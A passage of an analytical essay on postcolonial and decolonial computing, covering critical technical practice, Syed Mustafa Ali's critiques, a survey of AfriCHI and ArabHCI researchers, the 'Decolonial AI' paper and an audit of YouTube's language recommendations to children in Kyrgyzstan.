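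The phrase "same epistemological status" is less clear. It could mean that researchers should ask the same questions about a village technique and a laboratory technique, which is good advice. It could also mean that the two are equally reliable, which nobody can know without testing them. Researchers can respect the hand-delivered email for reaching people whom ordinary email cannot reach, and still acknowledge that it takes up to a day and that the postman can read it.

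### Appropriate technology and critical technical practice

Philip and her co-authors draw a lesson for designers from jugaad that puts them at odds with the appropriate technology movement, which might seem to share their aims. The movement grew up in the 1970s and 1980s in response to failed exports of equipment. The paper gives the example of an electric light that European designers made for Africa. They sealed its parts together so that users could not damage it, but this also kept users from adapting it when they needed to connect it to a power source far from the room they wanted to light. Supporters of appropriate technology argued for smaller devices that suited local needs, skills and materials.

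Philip and colleagues accept that design should start from local needs. But they object that "appropriate" implies a stable, knowable place "there", which a designer studies from "here" until she finds the right answer. They trace this habit to colonial rule, in which officials observed their subjects from above. The habit also leaves out the designer's part in the relationship between the two places.

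Philip, Irani and Dourish prefer critical technical practice, which Philip Agre proposed in 1997 after working in AI research. Many AI researchers in the 1980s assumed that an intelligent agent acts by making a plan and then carrying it out. Agre thought this described everyday activity poorly. With David Chapman he wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game by responding to its immediate situation without planning ahead. He also came to believe that his field's vocabulary hid the problem, since researchers could redescribe almost anything a person did as planning. In critical technical practice, people who build systems use such difficulties to uncover their own field's assumptions, then build something on different ones.

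HCI researchers and media artists took up the idea before AI researchers returned to it. It suits the third tactic because it requires builders to examine themselves as well as their users. But Philip and colleagues praise it for generating "more questions", and someone who needs a light tonight needs an answer. Appropriate technology is better suited to the problem that made the sealed light fail, since a visit to a few houses would have shown the designers how far away the power was. A designer could combine the two approaches by making that visit and also asking why she had assumed that users would only break things.

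### Knowledge that travels the other way

A researcher following the fourth tactic looks for knowledge that moves in the opposite direction to the one diffusionists expect, and for the people, laws and money that move with it.

Philip and colleagues take their historical support from David Arnold, a historian of South Asia, whose *Europe, Technology, and Colonialism in the 20th Century* (2005) gives several examples of technology that reached Europe from its colonies. Engineers in nineteenth-century India used a local method of sinking wells to lay bridge foundations. From the early sixteenth century, Europeans learned about painkillers and other medicinal plants from Native Americans. British officials in India developed fingerprinting, which police forces across Europe then adopted. Europeans often forgot where such knowledge came from, which is a good reason to trace its origins.

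Arnold's examples support different conclusions. The wells and the plants show Europeans learning from the people they colonised. British officials developed fingerprinting in India, so that example shows only that Europeans invented things in the colonies. Other knowledge, such as the irrigation methods that engineers passed between India, Australia and the south-western United States, bypassed Europe almost entirely. Arnold therefore proposes a web of exchanges, rather than a flow simply from the colonies to Europe. He also concedes that the direct technological influence of the world outside Europe may be harder to see in the twentieth century than in almost any earlier one.

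That concession matters for a tactic about computing. A researcher who looks for counterexamples to diffusionism will nearly always find some. A few are enough to show that knowledge did not move in only one direction, so the tactic is a good corrective to a history that mentions only Europe and America. But finding out how much knowledge moved each way requires measuring it, which a collection of counterexamples cannot do.

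The article's example is the Mukurtu Wumpurrarni-kari Archive, a digital collection that Warumungu people in Australia developed with the scholar Kimberly Christen and software developers. Kinship affects which things Warumungu people are free to see and speak about and which they should look away from. The archive follows these rules, so two members of the same community may be able to open different items. It helps pass on stories to children who go to school in town, away from the land their kin belong to. Warumungu people also use representations of their culture to attract allies and grants, and to negotiate with the Australian state.

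The archive fits neither of the models that debates about digital property usually offer, private ownership and a public commons. In a commons anyone may look, and a private owner may admit or exclude anyone, or sell. In the archive, a person's right to see an item comes from her place among her relatives, and the community can renegotiate that right. The technical step was probably modest, since software had long been able to restrict files to particular groups of users. The archive was unusual because Warumungu people defined the groups, and defined them by kinship rather than by job or payment.

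The archive is less convincing as evidence for the fourth tactic. Philip and colleagues show a new technical practice taking shape outside the usual centres, with help from outsiders, but they do not show it travelling back to those centres. Later events support them better, since Christen and her collaborators developed the idea into Mukurtu CMS, a free, open-source platform from Washington State University. Indigenous communities in other countries, including the United States, have used it for their own collections.

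This is in tension with the article's warning against treating practices like the archive as a nobler way of life, or as a source of better solutions to distribute around the world. Philip and colleagues consider it as much of a mistake to adapt "their" solution for "us" as the reverse. Read strictly, the warning would count against Mukurtu CMS. But the platform lets each community write its own rules rather than adopt Warumungu kinship rules, so the people who install it still have to settle among themselves who may see what.

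## Criticism from decolonial computing and use in AI research

Philip and colleagues wrote for designers and scholars who could change one project at a time. Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University in Britain, thinks that working project by project leaves too much unchanged. In *A Brief Introduction to Decolonial Computing* (2016), an essay for a student magazine, he presents decolonial computing as a rival approach and lists what he thinks postcolonial computing lacks.

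Ali starts from coloniality, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for patterns of power and knowledge that began under colonialism and have outlasted it. In the history Ali draws from Quijano and other decolonial thinkers, European empires began in 1492 to build a world economy with Europe at the core and everyone else at the periphery, and people's place in it depended more on race than on capital. He uses "decolonial computing" to mean examining computing from that periphery. Researchers who adopt it ask who is doing computing and where, and they try to design systems with and for people at the margins.

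Ali also argues that there is no modernity without colonialism, and that computing, being modern, is therefore "colonial through and through". This argument is too broad. It would also apply to vaccines and bicycles, so it cannot help a designer choose between two modern systems. Philip and colleagues examine how a particular laptop or sales lead came about, which at least gives them a way to tell one case from another.

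### Economics and European theory

One of Ali's two criticisms of the theory behind postcolonial computing is that postcolonial theory tends to neglect economics. This fits the 2012 article poorly, because assembly-line labour, American trade pressure on Brazil and online piecework are central to three of its five tactics. But the article lacks a theory of how these things connect. Philip and colleagues quote Warwick Anderson's hope that postcolonial studies might explain political economies as systems, or at least offer "threads to follow through the labyrinth", and they attempt only the second. Ali has a theory of the whole system, but his essay doesn't discuss factories, wages or trade disputes.

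The second charge is that postcolonial theory depends on Foucault, Lacan and Derrida, and so remains "a Eurocentric critique of Eurocentrism". This charge fits better than the first, since Philip and her co-authors take most of their concepts from European and American thinkers. But Ali does much the same. He explains the spread of computing with Heidegger's "standing-reserve", which Philip and her co-authors apply to the women who assemble laptops. He takes his account of the world economy from the American sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein. Since decolonial computing also uses Heidegger's concept, the concept's German origin cannot by itself count against postcolonial computing.

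### Race and reparations

The complaint about race is stronger. Ali first directs it at a later 2012 paper by Dourish and Scott Mainwaring on the "colonial impulse" of ubiquitous computing, which puts computers into everyday objects and places. He then extends it to other supporters of postcolonial computing, who speak of culture, colonialism and power instead of race. "Postcolonial Computing: A Tactical Survey" mentions "third world children of color", "feminized Asian labor" and the stereotype of Asians as good at mathematics, but it has no theory of race and never uses the word. Its list of the cultures one person may belong to includes ethnicity, nationhood, class and gender, but not race.

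Ali's criticism of work in Dourish's own field offers one way to test whether a theory of race would have changed the paper's analysis. In *Where the Action Is*, Dourish drew on philosophy of the body to explain how people interact with computers. Ali objects that such work treats the body as having no race, and that theorists who are mostly white, male and Western then present that body as everyone's.

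Ali's *Decolonising Computing?*, a later talk for Black History Month, illustrates this with two examples. In the first, a soap dispenser responds to white hands but not to black ones. An engineer who thinks only of "the hand" in general has no reason to test the sensor on dark skin. In the second, Hewlett-Packard's face-tracking software follows a white woman's face but not her Black friend's.

More testing would fix the dispenser without any theory, but Ali argues that it would not fix everything. He discusses a 2018 essay on bias in AI, which argues that more diverse training data can help designers perfect "vast instruments of surveillance and classification". If the police use face recognition mainly in Black neighbourhoods, software that recognises Black faces better also makes the people who live there easier to track. An engineer counting errors would record an improvement, but someone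 who knows the history of race and policing would first ask where the police plan to use the software. "Postcolonial Computing: A Tactical Survey" could have deepened its own cases with similar questions, such as why so many of the women on the assembly line are Asian.

The article doesn't discuss reparations, so that charge is correct. Ali had already made it in 2014, objecting to a sentence in the article's abstract about the need to "move forward together" and not stay "mired in regretful contemplation of past biases". Lazem, Giglitto and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges and Paradoxes in Decolonising HCI*, quote his reply that such biases "persist in the present and into the foreseeable future". This is a harsh reading of the whole article, since Philip and colleagues write in their conclusion that postcolonial computing "does not imply the historical end of colonialism", and their main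 cases concern recent events. But the article acknowledges that the harm continues without discussing who should pay for it.

Dourish came closer in his paper with Mainwaring. They wrote that designers who keep asking what to make next lose sight of "our ongoing responsibilities for what we built yesterday". Ali quotes this and asks who "we" are. The question is fair, since the owner of a computer company and a worker in its factory did not build yesterday's computers on the same terms. Yet Ali's own essay is nearly as brief on reparations as the work he criticises, and he does not say who owes what to whom.

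### Ali's later doubts

In another talk, *Decolonising Computing (?)*, Ali calls for serious thought about redistributing wealth, knowledge, land and technological infrastructure. He also calls for degrowth, which in computing would mean a "qualified de-computerisation", and doubts that anyone can be committed to decolonisation without opposing capitalism.

Ali also admits to "increasing pessimism about the prospects for decolonising computing". In the Black History Month talk, he explains that the question mark in the title signals "ambivalence, possibly agnosticism" about whether it can be done at all. He has become more pessimistic even though he has softened his premise. In 2016 he called computing "inherently colonial in some sense", but in *Decolonising Computing (?)* he allows that its link to colonialism may be a historical accident that people could in principle undo. He is pessimistic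 about computing in its present form, which grew out of the Second World War and the Cold War and now turns more and more of human life into data.

Ali quotes Paula Chakravartty and Mara Mills, who share his doubt. In a 2018 roundtable on decolonial computing in the journal *Catalyst*, they asked whether a technology that drives modern capitalism can be decolonised or turned to other ends. The question applies less to Philip, Irani and Dourish because they never promised to decolonise computing. A tactic can improve one project even if the industry stays as it is. But someone who wants to change the industry learns little from them about how to do it.

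### Researchers in Africa and the Arab world

Lazem and her five co-authors, who come from Egypt, Italy, Nigeria and Namibia, examined two research communities that already work from what Ali calls the periphery. AfriCHI is a conference series on human–computer interaction, held in Kenya in 2016 and in Namibia in 2018. Its organisers seated panels in circles, so that nobody was the expert in front of an audience, and invited community elders to present their own design work. ArabHCI began partly because its founders were tired of Western researchers using Arabs as case studies of the Arab Spring and the refugee crisis. One submission to its 2017 workshop was titled "Arabs Are Not Refugees Nor Terrorists".

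Lazem and colleagues sent an anonymous online survey to 45 AfriCHI committee members, 17 of whom replied, and 6 ArabHCI organisers, 3 of whom replied. Twelve of the AfriCHI members replied only after a personal message from someone they knew. Nineteen of the 20 respondents had heard of decolonisation. The researchers planned to ask people who knew the word whether its lessons mattered to their research, and to ask everyone else the same about "putting emphasis on local knowledge". By mistake, the survey let people answer both sets of questions, and 16 answered the one about local knowledge.

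The mistake produced the most interesting result, because some respondents answered the two wordings differently, though the researchers thought they meant much the same. One did not want decolonisation "imposed on all research done in Africa", but wanted action to support work on local knowledge. Twenty volunteers cannot represent African or Arab researchers in general, especially when the founder of AfriCHI and a co-founder of ArabHCI are among the paper's authors. But the answers suggest that the word "decolonisation" can put off people who like the idea.

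Lazem and colleagues describe three paradoxes, drawn from the survey, the literature and their own experience. In the terminology paradox, a local researcher who says "decolonisation" uses vocabulary that Western scholars largely produced, and may seem to accuse her Western partners of colonialism. If she avoids the word, she has to state her concerns in the terms of ICT4D or postcolonial theory, which also come from the West.

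The ethical paradox is that local researchers want to give weight to local knowledge, but depend for money and careers on Western funders, partners and reviewers who may discount it. Two of the authors had worked on an internationally funded project in Egypt to design phone apps that would preserve Bedouin songs and poems. The project tried to give local designers the lead, but in an exercise about power, the designers still placed most of it with the funders and academics. They thought these groups also gained the most.

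The same project is evidence for the third paradox, micro-colonisation, in which local researchers treat colonialism as over, adopt supposedly global methods and repeat colonial habits at home. The Egyptian designers were themselves outsiders among the Bedouin, and sometimes showed them little empathy and treated them as exotic.

Lazem and colleagues treat a respondent who values decolonisation as support for their argument and one who thinks it belongs to the past as an example of micro-colonisation, so it is hard to see what answer would count against them. They are frank about the vocabulary, though, and concede that outsiders "assigned" this political stance to the periphery.

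Lazem and colleagues are more convincing when they can point to facts, as in their answer to a respondent who dismissed the whole subject by saying "I am doing research on AI which is the same everywhere". They reply that the internet text used to train AI models leans towards Western content, and that systems which personalise what people see assume that everyone has a private device, which many women in poorer countries do not.

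### "Decolonial AI"

The clearest link between the 2012 article and AI research is *Decolonial AI* (2020), by Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Png at Oxford. They want AI researchers to use the history of colonialism to anticipate harm, and they identify five "sites of coloniality", where they see present inequalities as a continuation of colonial ones.

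| Site | An example from the paper |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic decision systems | Face recognition that fails to detect Black faces |
| Ghost work | Prisoners and poor people who label training data |
| Beta-testing | Cambridge Analytica's trials of election tools in Nigeria and Kenya |
| National policies and AI governance | The refusal of India, Indonesia and South Africa to sign a 2019 declaration on data flows |
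| International social development | "AI for Good" projects that treat technology as the answer to poverty |

The examples vary in strength. Mohamed and colleagues write that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in American and British elections. But the Kenyan election came after the 2016 American presidential election, for which the company is best known, so it could not have been a test for that campaign. The order of the elections does not affect the broader point that companies test products where data protection is weak.

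Mohamed and colleagues offer AI researchers three tactics of their own. The first is critical technical practice, in which researchers examine their assumptions as they build. The second is "reverse tutelage", in which people at the centre learn from people at the periphery. Their example is software that scores how toxic a comment is. Users harmed by the software exposed its faults, and its makers improved later versions. The third is to help renew "affective and political communities", in which users and developers work together in solidarity and people have the means to contest a system.

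The paper's debts to other work are easy to run together:

- From the 2012 article it takes its definition of a tactic. Mohamed and colleagues write that tactics lead to no conclusive method, and quote Philip, Irani and Dourish on the "contingent and collaborative construction of other narratives". There is probably a second, unacknowledged debt. The article contrasts "good conscience design interventions" with a practice that is "provocative" and raises "more questions", and the 2020 paper wants to move beyond "good-conscience design" to work that "continuously generates provocative questions".
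- From the 2010 CHI paper it takes support for its remarks on power in product design and on the failings of ICT4D.
- From Philip Agre it takes critical technical practice, which the 2012 article had also recommended.
- From Quijano, Walter Mignolo and Nelson Maldonado-Torres it takes coloniality, the idea behind all five sites.

Mohamed and colleagues credit reverse tutelage to Priyamvada Gopal's history of how anti-colonial movements influenced dissent in Britain, though it resembles the article's fourth tactic, which is to look for knowledge moving against the expected flow. The 2020 paper takes its idea of what kind of advice to give from the article, but most of its account of what is wrong comes from decolonial theory.

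The paper also discusses value alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on human values. Safety researchers describe a gap between what people want a system to do and what it does. Mohamed and colleagues ask whose wishes count and who has the power to state them. They call for researchers to discuss "social safety" alongside technical safety. They also criticise the Asilomar principles, an early set of AI guidelines from 2017, for focusing on autonomous weapons and advanced AI without acknowledging that people in conflict zones in developing countries face such dangers first.

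They give this only a few sentences and never define social safety, but an example from their introduction shows what it could mean. Hospitals in the United States used an algorithm to choose patients for extra care. It treated past spending on a patient as a sign of need, and turned away African-American patients at a higher rate than white ones. A safety researcher can describe this as a badly specified goal and replace spending with a better measure of illness. That repair is worth making, but it doesn't explain why spending was such a poor guide to Black patients' needs, or why the people who bought the software cared so much about cost.

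Mohamed and colleagues also report criticism of decolonial theory. They warn that the terms "metropole" and "periphery" can reduce people to either powerful or oppressed. Citing the philosopher Gregory Pappas, they also warn against grand histories of injustice and "speaking for the oppressed". They respond by bringing in other theories, which hardly helps, since a scholar can speak for the oppressed using any theory. A better safeguard is to start with a worry people have already expressed and check whether it is justified.

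### An audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan

Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026), in *Empire Amplifier*, did this with YouTube's recommendation system. Kyrgyzstan belonged to the Soviet Union, where Russian was compulsory in schools and necessary for a good career. The team had spent about eight months with 15 families in Bishkek, the capital, where parents feared that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. Of 74 videos the researchers saw children watch, 70 were in Russian.

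To find out whether YouTube was steering the children, Escher and colleagues set up automated browsers inside the country to imitate users. Some opened the homepage, some typed in popular searches, and some watched ten videos to establish an interest and then browsed for eight more steps. Students in Bishkek labelled the languages in all 10,741 videos the browsers collected.

New users in both Bishkek and Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian, saw about as much Kyrgyz as Russian on the homepage. Search results favored Russian more clearly. Even with equal numbers of search terms in each language, children's topics brought up more Russian and much less Kyrgyz than adults' topics did. For words spelled the same in both languages, such as "TikTok", the odds of a Russian result were nearly five times those of a Kyrgyz one.

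Browsers that had played Kyrgyz children's videos got mostly Kyrgyz suggestions at first, but by the eighth step, English videos and wordless videos each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. Browsers that had played Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting Kyrgyz suggestions. So YouTube can sustain a Kyrgyz audience. The drift in children's recommendations was partly towards English, which fits the paper's theme of Russian empire less well than the search results do.

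Escher and colleagues show that a shortage of Kyrgyz videos is not the whole explanation, since two channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours for children. They also argue that if supply were the deciding factor, English would dominate. But a system that followed what was popular among local viewers might also favour Russian, and the audit cannot rule this out. In that case, the Soviet past would explain the large audience for Russian videos, and YouTube would be passing that advantage on to the next generation without anyone at the company intending it.

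The audit also points to steps parents can take. A browser that played a Kyrgyz-speaking adult's videos before a child's, as if the two shared a phone, received more Kyrgyz suggestions, even if the child's videos were in Russian. Parents can also translate a child's search into Kyrgyz before typing it in.

Escher and colleagues cite the 2010 CHI paper, Ali's 2016 essay, Dourish and Mainwaring, and Lazem and her co-authors, but not the 2012 article. Their method still resembles its fifth tactic, because they began with one community's circumstances and used these to decide what to measure. For example, they labelled the ethnicity of people in the videos with categories that a Kyrgyz author chose, such as "Slavic" and "Person from the Caucasus", instead of American racial categories. When they repeated the audit in Algeria, a former French colony, they expected YouTube to favour French. YouTube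 mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, and the team decided that it could not interpret the result without knowing what Algerians themselves were worried about.
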